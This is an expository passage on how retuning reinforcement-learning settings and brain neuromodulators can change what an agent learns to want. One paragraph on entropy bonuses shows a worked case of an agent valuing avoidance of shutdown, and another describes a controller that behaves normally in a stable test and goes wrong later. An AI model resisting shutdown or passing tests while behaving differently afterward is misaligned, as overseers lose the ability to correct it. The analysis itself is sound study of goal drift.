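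The brain may also use many ratios at once. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors, and argued that together they encode the whole range of possible rewards. Three channels with ratios of 1/3, 1 and 3 would learn values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the 50% gamble, but all three would learn 0.6 for the sure payment, so the spread between channels shows which option is uncertain. An agent that averaged the three equally would take the sure payment. If an engineer raised the weight of the most optimistic channel above 60% and split the rest equally between the other two, the agent would immediately switch to the gamble, with no change in any stored value.

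### Policy churn

In a table, learning about one situation leaves the values for all the others alone. A neural network stores its values in shared connection weights, so an update for one situation can change the agent's choices in another. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a first-order formula for this side effect. If the agent updates its value in situation s, the value in another situation s′ changes by about

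α × k(s′, s) × δ(s)

Here k measures how far the two values depend on the same weights in the same way, and it is zero when each value is stored separately in a table. Suppose k = 0.5 and the agent has a prediction error of −1. The value in the other situation falls by 0.005 at α = 0.01 and by 0.05 at α = 0.1. If the values of the best two actions there differ by 0.02, and the update affects only the better one, the larger α changes which action the agent chooses, even though it has learned nothing new about that situation.

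Such reversals are common. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared the preferred actions of agents learning to play Atari games before and after a single update. The preferred action changed in about 10% of situations. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, that means about a million changes in each situation on average. The team also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to produce that much change, and the median guess was 1,000.

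Churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. In the game Pong, where the trained agent arguably played perfectly, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update. Schaul and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when the agent trained on a fixed set of experiences, and when it learned from the total reward that followed instead of its own predictions. It dropped sharply when they froze the deep part of the network and trained only a linear layer. An algorithm that widened the gap in value between the best action and the rest also reduced churn considerably. They concluded that churn probably requires both a deep network and noisy updates, and listed large learning rates as one possible source of the noise.

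Most of this churn seems to have affected neither goals nor skill. Many policies earn the same reward, for example when a character can reach a ledge by going up and then left or left and then up, or when pressing a button has no effect during a fall. An agent can keep switching among such policies without losing reward. But constant reward can also hide a changed goal, as the agents that ran past the coin showed, and Schaul and colleagues did not separate the intended goal from proxies in their games. Because of churn, an engineer can't detect drift just by counting how many of an agent's choices have changed since retuning. That count needs to be compared with how many would have changed over the same number of updates at the old setting.

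Reducing churn can also reduce useful exploration. When the team switched off the agents' deliberate random moves, most still learned well, because churn led them to try different things. When the team also made the agents act on an older copy of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. An engineer who lowered α to steady an agent's choices might therefore also make it explore less.

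Churn also occurs in agents that use a separate actor instead of choosing directly from stored values. Tang and Berseth found it in three widely used methods of this kind. Changes in the critic's values disturb the actor, which then disturbs what the critic learns, so errors can build up over time. They added a penalty for changing the network's outputs on situations outside the current update, which reduced churn and improved performance on most tasks. For one simulated robot with a network four times the usual width, the final score rose from about 3,000 to 4,900. An engineer could use such a penalty to keep α high enough for learning while limiting its side effects.

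### Forgetting earlier tasks

Side effects also accumulate when training moves to a new task without revisiting the old one. A network can then lose its old values without any new experience of the old task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A table has a milder version, because new rewards gradually replace old ones in each estimate. After 22 new rewards, the old estimate keeps about 10% of its weight at α = 0.1 and 80% at α = 0.01.

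In recent experiments, a higher learning rate made forgetting worse. *CapTrack* (2026) trained the small language model Llama-3.1-8B on legal text, using three sizes of trainable add-on. For every size, raising the learning rate improved performance on the legal material and reduced what the model retained from before. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026), image classifiers learned a set of 100 categories a few at a time. The smallest starting rate generally gave the least forgetting, but it did not necessarily improve overall accuracy, because the classifiers also learned the new categories less well. *CapTrack* concludes that tuning the learning rate gives little control over forgetting unless new learning is limited too.

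The learning rate used earlier in training also matters, but in the opposite direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a larger rate in a language model's first, general training phase gave a better balance between learning and forgetting later. A likely reason is that training at rate α tends to hold the steepest curvature of the error surface near 2/α, because a learner taking large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley. That limit is 200 at α = 0.01 and 20 at α = 0.1. If later training moves the weights by 0.1 in the steepest direction, the error on the old material rises by half the curvature times 0.1², which is 1.0 for the agent trained at α = 0.01 and 0.1 for the one trained at α = 0.1. Two agents with the same goals and current α could therefore differ in how easily new learning disturbs those goals.

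A drop in performance is an imperfect measure of forgetting. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate drop in its score, or keep outdated beliefs and still do well. They define forgetting as inconsistency in the learner's own predictions. Data generated from a learner's predictions contain nothing new to it, so learning from them should not, on average, change what it predicts. If its predictions do change, the update has destroyed information. By this measure, they found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, even when the task stayed the same. Some forgetting also helped, since the networks that learned most efficiently forgot a moderate amount.

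Suppose an agent learns to seek a red object, then trains for a long time at a high learning rate on a blue one, and can no longer reach red objects. Reaching either object would take little skill if both were one step away, so an agent that still chose red would have kept its goal but forgotten how to navigate to it. Brown and Young's maze agents kept such preferences through a second stage of training at a learning rate of 0.0001. Repeating that stage at higher rates would show how high the rate must be before the preferences begin to fade.

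### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also leave a network unable to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks that did not get harder. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network or worse. This happened at all three learning rates the team reported, from 0.0001 to 0.01.

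Part of the cause is that some of the network's units die, meaning they output zero for every input. A dead unit also passes back a gradient of zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In another test, where the networks recognized digits with scrambled pixels, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks at α = 0.01. With Adam, a standard method for training reinforcement learning agents, the share levelled off at about 60%. Raising α doesn't revive these units, because a gradient of zero multiplied by any learning rate is still zero. An engineer who looks only at α may therefore overestimate how much of the agent can still learn.

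Loss of plasticity can be severe even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to move forward efficiently, without changing the reward or the ground. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The agent seems to have lost its skill, since nothing suggests that it had begun to pursue anything else, although the researchers did not test for that. Loss of plasticity might also preserve a goal that ought to change. If an engineer corrected the innate reward of an agent that could no longer learn, the agent would keep pursuing the goal it had learned from the old reward.

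Dohare and colleagues prevented the collapse by resetting a few of the least-used units to random values during training, often only one in several hundred updates, and adding a small penalty on large weights. Later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the agent and its environment:

- Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that it disappeared in their tasks when a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, processed stored past experiences.
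- In *Forager* (2026), an agent that chose from stored values showed no severe loss. An agent with a separate actor did, but pulling its weights towards their starting values prevented it.
- *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier tests exaggerated the problem by switching tasks abruptly, and shows that networks can stay plastic when tasks change gradually.

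Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn grows as plasticity declines, because updates for different situations become increasingly alike. In the formula above, k rises for many pairs of situations at once. Penalizing churn improved learning in most of their 24 test environments. Each update may therefore have larger side effects in an old network than in a new one, even at the same α, so a learning rate that was safe early in an agent's life may not be safe later.

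Some of these remedies could themselves weaken learned goals. Pulling a network's weights back towards their starting values weakens anything the agent does not keep relearning, because the starting weights contain none of its goals. Resetting only the least-used units is gentler, but a goal that rarely affects behaviour might depend on those units. These studies measured performance, which would not reveal either kind of loss.

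### Drugs and learning rates in people

If acetylcholine sets the learning rate, as Doya proposed, raising it should make people learn faster. Simone Vossel and colleagues tested this in 2014 by giving 16 healthy volunteers galantamine, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine. The volunteers had to look quickly at a target after a cue that was sometimes misleading, and the proportion of misleading cues changed over time. Their eye movements suggested that the drug made them update their beliefs about the cue faster, without changing how strongly they acted on those beliefs. That fits Doya's proposal, but the study was small and measured where people looked rather than what they valued.

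Researchers have studied the catecholamines, dopamine and noradrenaline, more. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (Cook, Swart and colleagues, 2019) reports that several earlier drug studies found that learning rates rose when these chemicals were more available, and one found that they fell when the chemicals were less available. Most of the studies that found a rise used tasks where a high learning rate was always best, so they could not distinguish a drug that simply raises the learning rate from one that helps people adjust it.

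Cook and colleagues designed a task to separate the two. On two days, 102 volunteers took either 20 mg of methylphenidate, which blocks the reuptake of dopamine and noradrenaline, or a placebo. They chose repeatedly between a blue and a green box to win points. In stable phases the odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials, and in volatile phases they changed every 10 to 30. A frame around one box also showed them advice, which was sometimes wrong. The table gives the average rates for learning from their own wins and losses, with the best possible rates in the team's simulations.

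| | Stable phases | Volatile phases |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.299 | 0.353 |
| Best possible | 0.16 | 0.21 |

People learned faster on the drug when the odds were changing, but on placebo they learned at the same rate in both phases. The estimate of β did not differ clearly between the two days, and the drug had no clear effect on how people learned about the advice. People chose the better box 69% of the time with or without the drug. By the jitter formula, lowering α from 0.331 to 0.299 would reduce the spread of an estimate by only about 6%, so a large gain in accuracy was unlikely.

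In reviews published with the paper, referees raised doubts that limit what Cook and colleagues can conclude. The drug mainly lowered the learning rate in stable phases, but that change alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The volunteers did not adjust their learning rate on placebo, although people in earlier studies did so without any drug. The drug might also have improved working memory, although an analysis of how choices depended on the previous three trials gave no sign that the drug's effect was confined to the most recent one. The experiment had too few trials to estimate separate rates for wins and losses reliably, so it cannot show whether the drug altered the ratio of α₊ to α₋ and with it people's attitude to risk.

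If the result holds, methylphenidate changes how the brain chooses α, not just the level of α. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of how the brain might make this choice. In the model, the locus coeruleus, the brain's main noradrenaline source, uses rewards and prediction errors to estimate how fast the world is changing, and sets α accordingly. In simulations, α rose when the odds kept changing, but not when the odds were fixed and outcomes were merely hard to predict. O'Callaghan and colleagues' atomoxetine trial found no clear change in α, which is harder to fit with this model, although the trial's fixed odds gave patients little reason to adjust α.

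In a brain-like AI with this kind of controller, an engineer could override α directly or alter the controller. An altered controller might behave normally throughout a test in a stable environment, then set α too high once the environment began to change. The agent's values would therefore be most exposed to noise, and its network most prone to churn and forgetting, in unfamiliar situations.

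## Changing how much the agent explores

An agent that stops trying an option cannot correct a mistaken estimate of that option's value, so designers usually make agents choose something other than the option they rate highest some of the time. There are three common ways to do this. Whether changing exploration affects the agent's goals depends on which method the designer chose and on how the agent learns.

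### Random moves, softmax and a bonus for variety

In the simplest method, the agent picks at random among all its actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest stored value. Lee and colleagues note that most agents that choose by stored value still explore this way, with ε falling steadily during training.

Softmax choice takes the size of a mistake into account. With learned values of 9, 4 and 1, an agent with ε = 0.1 chooses the best option 93% of the time and each of the others 3%. A softmax agent at β = 1 chooses the same three options 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03% of the time. If the third option were a disaster with a learned value of −100, the agent with ε = 0.1 would still choose it 3% of the time, while the softmax agent would practically never choose it.

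The third method gives the agent extra reward for being unpredictable. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and ln n if it picks evenly among n actions. The agent receives its ordinary reward plus τ times this entropy, where τ is the temperature. For a single choice, the policy that maximizes average value plus this bonus is softmax with β = 1/τ. Over several steps, this method differs from softmax because the bonus for later choices can become part of the value of earlier ones.

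The temperature does not fully determine how much a large agent explores, because the agent's network only approximates the softmax policy. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared two measures of the gap between the network's policy and the softmax policy. One, the forward KL divergence, heavily penalizes a network for neglecting any good action. In simple tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed, using this measure could lead to more exploration but a worse final policy. With discrete actions and on standard benchmarks, the choice of measure made no significant difference.

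### An agent that allows for its own slips

Exploration can affect learned values even without a bonus. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning rules, differ only in what they assume the agent will do next:

Q-learning: δ = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q  
SARSA: δ = r + γ × (Q of the action the agent actually takes next) − Q

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of the best behaviour even while the agent is behaving differently. SARSA is on-policy, so its values account for the reward the agent loses through its own random moves. It is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.

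Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto show the difference in the *Q-learning* section of their textbook, using a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1.

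Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent has a 10% chance of moving at random, and one in four random moves takes it over the edge. It therefore falls on more than a fifth of crossings. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two steps, while falls reduce the edge route's reward by more than 20 units per crossing on average. Q-learning therefore collects less reward than SARSA during training, although its route is better for an agent that makes no random moves.

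If ε falls gradually to zero, both agents end up on the edge. If its value estimates are accurate, SARSA should start to prefer the edge to the row above it when ε drops below about 0.8%. The route changes, but the goal stays the same because both agents are still heading for the same square.

The same mechanism can change an agent's goal if different routes lead to different rewards. Suppose a rat can get food worth 4 on safe ground or food worth 10 at the end of a ledge five squares long. One random move in four on the ledge ends in a fall, which costs 100 and ends the trial. At ε = 0.1, the rat falls on 11.9% of trips along the ledge. Ignoring delay, SARSA's value for the ledge route is 0.881 × 10 − 0.119 × 100 = −3.1, so the rat prefers the food worth 4. At ε = 0.02, the value of the ledge route is 7.3, so the rat prefers the food worth 10. The preference switches at ε ≈ 0.045. Q-learning's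 value for the ledge route is 10 at every ε.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth give a similar case in the *On-Policy Learning* section of their textbook. With 20% exploration, SARSA learns a value of 9.27 for going right from a certain square and 7.90 for going up. With 10% exploration, the values are 13.04 for going right and 13.95 for going up, so going up becomes the preferred action. Q-learning's values are 19.48 for going right and 23.28 for going up, whatever the exploration rate.

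If an engineer expects to change ε later, Q-learning is therefore the safer choice for keeping the agent's goals stable, though the agent will have more accidents while exploration is high. But Sutton and Barto explain that Q-learning reaches the right values only if the agent keeps updating every action in every state and the learning rate falls in a suitable way. If ε is zero from the start, for example, the agent may never try the ledge.

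The SARSA rat also needs time to respond to a lower ε. Its stored value for the ledge is still −3.1, and it now tries the ledge less often, so it can be slow to start preferring the ledge.

### When variety becomes a goal

An entropy bonus can change goals however well the agent covers its options, because the bonus is part of what it learns to maximize. If a state offers outcomes worth r₁, r₂ and so on, the best achievable sum of average reward and bonus is called its soft value:

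soft value = τ × ln(e^(r₁/τ) + e^(r₂/τ) + …)

This follows from the softmax rule, which chooses outcome i with probability pᵢ = e^(rᵢ/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum in brackets. Taking logs gives ln pᵢ = rᵢ/τ − ln Z, so the entropy is ln Z − r̄/τ, where r̄ is the average reward. Multiplying the entropy by τ and adding r̄ gives τ ln Z.

Now compare a state with a single outcome worth 1.0 to a state offering ten outcomes worth 0.8 each. The single outcome has a soft value of 1.0 at any temperature. The ten have a soft value of

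τ × ln(10 × e^(0.8/τ)) = 0.8 + τ ln 10 = 0.8 + 2.303τ

which exceeds 1.0 once τ is above 0.2/2.303, or about 0.087. Above that temperature the agent prefers the varied state, although nothing in it is worth as much as the single outcome. Above about 0.434, it would prefer ten outcomes worth nothing at all.

At τ = 0.2, the ten outcomes have a soft value of 1.26. An agent that chooses between the two states by softmax then takes the single outcome only 21% of the time. An ordinary softmax agent, whose stored values leave out the bonus, would take it 73% of the time at the same temperature. Raising the temperature further would bring the 73% closer to 50%, but the ordinary agent would never come to prefer the ten outcomes.

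Turning exploration off after training makes the distortion more visible. Suppose an engineer trains the agent at τ = 0.2, then freezes its learning and makes it always take the option with the highest stored value. The agent goes to the varied state every time, because the stored 1.26 still includes the bonus. To remove the preference, the engineer would have to let the agent relearn its values without the bonus, or use an agent that recalculates them each time it makes a choice.

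The bonus also depends on how the designer counts actions. If ten buttons all release the same food, the agent still receives a bonus of τ ln 10, even though it makes no difference which one it presses. Giving a robot more ways to do the same thing could therefore change where it prefers to be.

Over a long future, the bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that can always choose among ten equally good actions collects a bonus of 0.2 per step at τ = 0.087, or about 20 in total at γ = 0.99. If it treats being switched off as a state with no choices and no reward, it would give up almost 20 units of ordinary reward to avoid it. It would do this even if it had nothing else to gain, unlike an agent that keeps its options open to reach a later reward.

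Q-learning can also mistakenly favour variety. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, turning right ends the trial with a reward of zero. Turning left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Q-learning values that state by its highest action estimate, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Early in training, the agent goes left much more often than right. Even after long training, it goes left about 5% more often than is optimal at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. Double Q-learning largely avoids the error by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it.

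### Rewards the agent never finds

An agent can't learn to pursue a reward it has never encountered, so exploration helps determine which goals can form. Suppose food worth 1 lies just to the left of a rat's first fork, and food worth 10 lies to the right, behind nine more forks. The rat soon finds the near food and learns to turn left. With ε = 0.1, it turns right by chance on 5% of runs and has a 1 in 512 chance of guessing the other nine turns correctly, so it finds the far food about once in 10,240 runs. With ε = 0.01, it does so about once in 102,400 runs.

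Over 10,000 runs, the rat with the higher ε has a 62% chance of finding the far food at least once, compared with 9% for the other rat. The innate reward, the maze, γ and α are the same for both. A rat that never finds the food will never develop a preference for it. One discovery is not enough to create a goal, though, because value has to spread back through the forks over repeated visits.

A softmax agent also explores less as the known reward gets larger. At β = 1, a rat that values turning left at 1 and turning right at 0 turns right on 27% of runs. If turning left were worth 10, the rat would turn right about once in 22,000 runs. Scaling up every reward would reduce exploration in the same way as raising β.

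OIST describes two common ways to encourage exploration early and reduce it later. In annealing, the engineer gradually raises β as the agent learns. The other method is a novelty bonus, which gives extra reward for actions the agent has not yet tried in a given state. Because this bonus fades with experience, it can help an agent discover a goal without becoming a permanent goal itself. An entropy bonus, by contrast, continues until someone lowers τ.

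Lee and colleagues' algorithm adjusts β automatically. It trains several learners at once and sets β to the inverse of their disagreement, so exploration increases again when the world becomes unfamiliar.

Raising exploration in a mature agent could give it new goals without directly changing its old ones. The agent might discover a better way to serve its designers, or a source of innate reward that they had not anticipated. Lowering exploration later would not remove what it had learned. Tests run only immediately before and after the change could miss these new goals, because the agent might take a long time to find the rewards behind them.

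### Mice with extra dopamine

The clearest animal evidence that a neuromodulator can change choices without changing learning comes from mice with a genetic alteration that slows the removal of dopamine. This raises the background level of dopamine but leaves its brief bursts intact. *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, an article on dopamine and thrift, describes how these mice lived in cages where they earned all their food by pressing two levers. One lever always required 20 presses per pellet. The other required more as the experiment went on, rising from 40 presses to 200 in the main comparison. The levers swapped roles every 20 to 40 minutes.

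Ten normal mice came to favour whichever lever needed fewer presses for food. Ten mice with extra dopamine reacted just as quickly each time the easier lever changed, but then pressed both levers about equally. They ate more relative to their body weight but didn't gain weight. When both levers needed few presses, the two groups ate and pressed about the same amount, so the mice with extra dopamine were not simply hungrier or more active.

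The researchers then fitted a learning model to every press. The learning rate was nearly the same in normal mice (0.042) and altered mice (0.044), but β was lower in the altered mice, at 26.1 compared with 39.9. If two levers differed in learned value by 0.05 and nothing else affected the choice, that difference in β would lower the share of presses on the better lever from 88% to 79%. The researchers had expected extra dopamine to tie choices more closely to past reward and so raise β.

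In a second version of the experiment, the same lever took less effort throughout, and the two groups showed no significant differences. This counts against the idea that the altered mice had stopped caring about effort or enjoyed pressing for its own sake. But a lower β should have made their choices more random here too. With six mice in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The mice also had raised dopamine from birth because of the genetic alteration, so it was present during all their learning, unlike in an agent that an engineer retunes after training.

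Dopamine clearly can affect exploration, but the direction seems to depend on the method and the task. In *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, 63 people took 2 grams of tyrosine, from which the body makes dopamine and noradrenaline. They chose the best option about 1.6 percentage points more often than on placebo and switched options less. A higher β in the model explained these changes. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* distinguishes random choices from directed exploration, in which people deliberately sample options they know little about. *Beyond reward learning deficits* cites a drug study in which raising and lowering dopamine in mice had opposite effects on how random their choices were.

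### Noradrenaline drugs in people

Drugs that slow the removal of noradrenaline have not increased exploration in people, though they should according to the adaptive gain theory. In this influential account of noradrenaline, a high background level makes an animal explore.

Jepma and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the noradrenergic system in the exploration–exploitation trade-off*, gave 52 students either reboxetine (which slows the removal of noradrenaline), citalopram (which does the same for serotonin) or a placebo. The students chose 300 times among four slot machines whose payouts drifted. In another task, they could abandon a series of increasingly difficult sound comparisons and start a new one. Neither drug changed how much the students explored or how willing they were to abandon a series. The reboxetine dose did have an effect, since it widened the students' pupils and made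 them worse at a tracking test.

Atomoxetine, which slows noradrenaline's removal, reduced random exploration. In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017) tested 22 healthy volunteers on the drug and on placebo. In each game, the volunteers chose between two options, knowing whether they would make one, six or eleven choices. Exploration is more useful when there are more choices left, because players can use what they learn. When one option was less familiar, the estimated noise in the first choice, a measure of random exploration, rose from 5.2 in one-choice games to 9.8 in six-choice games on placebo, but only from 6.2 to 7.6 on atomoxetine. Directed exploration did not change. The smaller rise on atomoxetine was partly due to higher noise in one-choice games, so the evidence that the drug reduces noise in general is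 weaker than the contrast suggests.

In O'Callaghan and colleagues' study, atomoxetine more than tripled the fitted β in people with Parkinson's disease on trials where they could win money. But the patients chose the winning symbol on 66% of those trials with the drug and 63% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fitted α was also lower with the drug, though not clearly so, and slower learning can offset much of the gain from stricter choice. On trials where they could lose money, β rose less, but the patients avoided the losing symbol 67% of the time with the drug and 57% without it.

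Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, found that blocking noradrenaline receptors reduced random exploration, the opposite of what we would expect if noradrenaline simply lowered exploration. They gave each of 60 people propranolol (which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor), amisulpride (which blocks some dopamine receptors) or a placebo. Participants picked apples from one of three trees after seeing samples from some of them. In most rounds one tree was clearly worse, so picking it suggested a random choice like those governed by ε. People on propranolol picked the worse tree less often and made the same choice more often when a set of trees came up again. Propranolol did not affect how often they tried a tree they had seen no apples from, and amisulpride had no clear effect on random choices.

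People in this study seemed to use several kinds of exploration at once. The best model combined random choices, a novelty bonus and Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible value for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. It predicted 55% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. A drug may therefore change one kind of exploration without changing the others. A model with only β would represent that poorly.

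The propranolol result did not carry over to a different task. In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) gave the same dose to 24 of 69 volunteers. The volunteers decided whether to keep picking from a tree with a shrinking yield or spend time moving to another. The fitted β was almost identical on propranolol and placebo (p = 0.98). If anything, propranolol made people respond slightly less to the size of the last harvest, which suggests more random choice rather than less. The team cautions that the harvests varied too little for β to be a good measure in this task.

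The results may conflict because choices are most consistent at a moderate level of noradrenaline. A drug that raises noradrenaline could then make choices more consistent in some people and less consistent in others, depending on their starting levels. Parkinson's disease damages the brain's main source of noradrenaline, so atomoxetine may have brought the patients closer to the moderate level. Warren and colleagues also suggest that atomoxetine might have strengthened bursts of noradrenaline more than its background level, or acted through other neuromodulators. Atomoxetine can also raise dopamine in the frontal cortex.

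Animal experiments support the original theory better. Warren and colleagues describe one in which rats played against computer programs that tried to predict their choices. Raising noradrenaline release in the anterior cingulate cortex made it easier for the rats to play randomly, and suppressing it made it harder. That experiment targeted one brain area, whereas a pill reaches the whole brain.

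All the human studies gave single doses and measured choices within hours, so they show how people explored while the drug was active but not what they came to want. None tested whether people's learned values account for their own random choices, as SARSA's do. If people's values do, months on a drug that changed exploration could alter which risks seem worth taking, even if the drug didn't directly affect how people value reward.

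## How settings interact and what tuning studies have measured

A drug or an engineer's adjustment can change several settings at once, and each setting's effect often depends on the values of the others. AI researchers have studied such combinations on a large scale, but their aim was to find which settings let a new agent collect the most reward, not to measure goal drift.

### Changes that cancel or add up

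A softmax agent's choices between two options depend on β multiplied by the gap in their values. At β = 5, an agent choosing between options worth 1.0 and 0.8 picks the better one 73% of the time. If an engineer halves all rewards and doubles β, the agent at first picks the better option 88% of the time, because β takes effect immediately while the stored values still reflect the old rewards. The rate returns to 73% as the agent learns the new values.

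Other pairs of changes cancel out only in some choices. Lowering γ shrinks the value of delayed rewards and the gaps between them, which makes choices more random. If both options are six steps away, the same agent picks the better one 72% of the time at γ = 0.99 and 57% at γ = 0.8. Raising β to about 18 would restore the 72%. But with both changes in place, the agent would pick the better of two options one step away 95% of the time, up from 73% originally.

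One neuromodulator may also change several settings. In the model by Inglis and colleagues, dopamine alters the effective learning rate, whereas in the mice with extra dopamine the main change was in β. Doya's group conjectures that serotonin affects α, β and γ together. For example, a person with β = 5 and γ = 0.9 who chooses between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1.0 in six steps would wait on 54% of trials. A drug that raised γ to 0.99 would increase this to 90%. If the drug also lowered β to 2, the person would wait on 71% of trials, and a researcher who assumed that β was still 5 would estimate the new γ at 0.94. If β instead fell to 0.36, the person would still wait on 54% of trials, so the drug would appear to have no effect.

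### Normalization

Many training programs rescale an agent's learning signals automatically, which can undo a change in the scale of reward. In an agent with a separate actor and critic, the actor learns from advantages, which measure how much better or worse each action turned out than the critic expected. Programs commonly normalize a batch of advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so advantages of 2, 0 and −2 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, the advantages become 20, 0 and −20 once the critic has adjusted. Normalization turns these into the same three numbers as before, so the actor's learning doesn't change.

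Normalization also changes the effect of an entropy bonus. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation σ shifts the balance between reward and bonus as much as multiplying the temperature τ by σ would. A temperature of 0.01 therefore acts like 0.02 when σ is 2, and like 0.001 when σ is 0.1. If σ shrinks during training, an agent can explore less even with τ fixed.

Changing a single drive is harder to undo. The rat with drives for food and company values the left arm of its maze at 8 (3 for food and 5 for company) and the right arm at 10 (9 for food and 1 for company). Doubling the reward from company changes these totals to 13 and 11, so the rat now prefers the left arm. Normalizing the totals doesn't prevent this reversal, because it gives −1 and 1 before the change and 1 and −1 after it. The engineer could instead normalize each drive separately, which would give −1 and 1 for food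 and 1 and −1 for company, however large the multiplier. But the two arms would then tie, and the rat would lose its original preference for the right arm.

### A measure of sensitivity

Normalization should make an agent easier to tune, since the engineer no longer has to match other settings to the size of the rewards. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used way of training an actor and a critic. The study used PPO to train agents to control five simulated robot bodies and recorded the average reward they collected during learning.

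Rewards differ greatly between the bodies. The best settings for plain PPO earned about 2,312 with one called Halfcheetah and 33 with one called Swimmer. The team therefore rescaled the scores so that, for each body, 0 was the 5th percentile of all results and 1 was the 95th. If Γ(e, h) is the rescaled score in environment e with combination of settings h, the sensitivity Φ of an algorithm is

Φ = average over e of [highest Γ(e, h) for that e] − highest over h of [average Γ(e, h) over all e]

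The first term is the score when the engineer tunes the settings separately for each environment. The second is the score of the best single combination used everywhere. For example, suppose an engineer tries three combinations in two environments:

| Combination | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

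With separate tuning, A is used in the first environment and B in the second, for an average score of 0.85. The best single combination, C, scores 0.70, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.15. If a change to the algorithm raises A's score in the first environment to 1.0 and B's score in the second to 0.9, the tuned average rises to 0.95. The best single combination still scores 0.70, so the sensitivity rises to 0.25.

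Adkins and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They varied four settings:

- the actor's learning rate
- the critic's learning rate
- the entropy temperature τ
- λ, which controls how far the agent relies on the rewards that actually followed an action and how far on the critic's estimates

The study tested plain PPO and six normalized variants with 625 combinations of settings each, running every combination 200 times for each body, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. All three ways of normalizing advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The score rose by more than the sensitivity with the method described above, but by less with the two methods that divide advantages by the range between high and low returns. None of the variants clearly raised the score while lowering sensitivity.

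Normalization also changed which setting mattered most. When only one setting could be tuned for each body, the best choice was λ in plain PPO and the critic's learning rate in the two range-based variants. In one of those variants, the best learning rate for the actor was 0.01 with Swimmer and 0.0001 with Halfcheetah. So a method that cancels the reward scale in the equations can leave an agent more dependent on its other settings.

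Settings can be unsafe to change even when sensitivity is low. If C had scored 1 in both environments while A and B scored 0, Φ would be zero because C would be best in both. Switching from C to A or B would still drop the agent's score from 1 to 0.

### Which settings matter most

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) covered many more algorithms and tasks, with 162,864 policies trained using ten algorithms on 114 datasets from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. All the algorithms learned from fixed recordings of other agents or people, either through offline reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards in the recordings, or by imitating the recorded actions. Because none could try an action during training and see the result, the study has little bearing on exploration.

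For each algorithm and dataset, the team calculated the absolute rank correlation between each setting and the final score, then divided it by the sum for all the settings. Correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, would give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Most algorithms responded mainly to one to three settings. In BCQ, an offline method that keeps close to the recorded actions, the top three of 11 settings typically made up 71% of the total on the robot and maze tasks, compared with 27% if all settings had equal shares.

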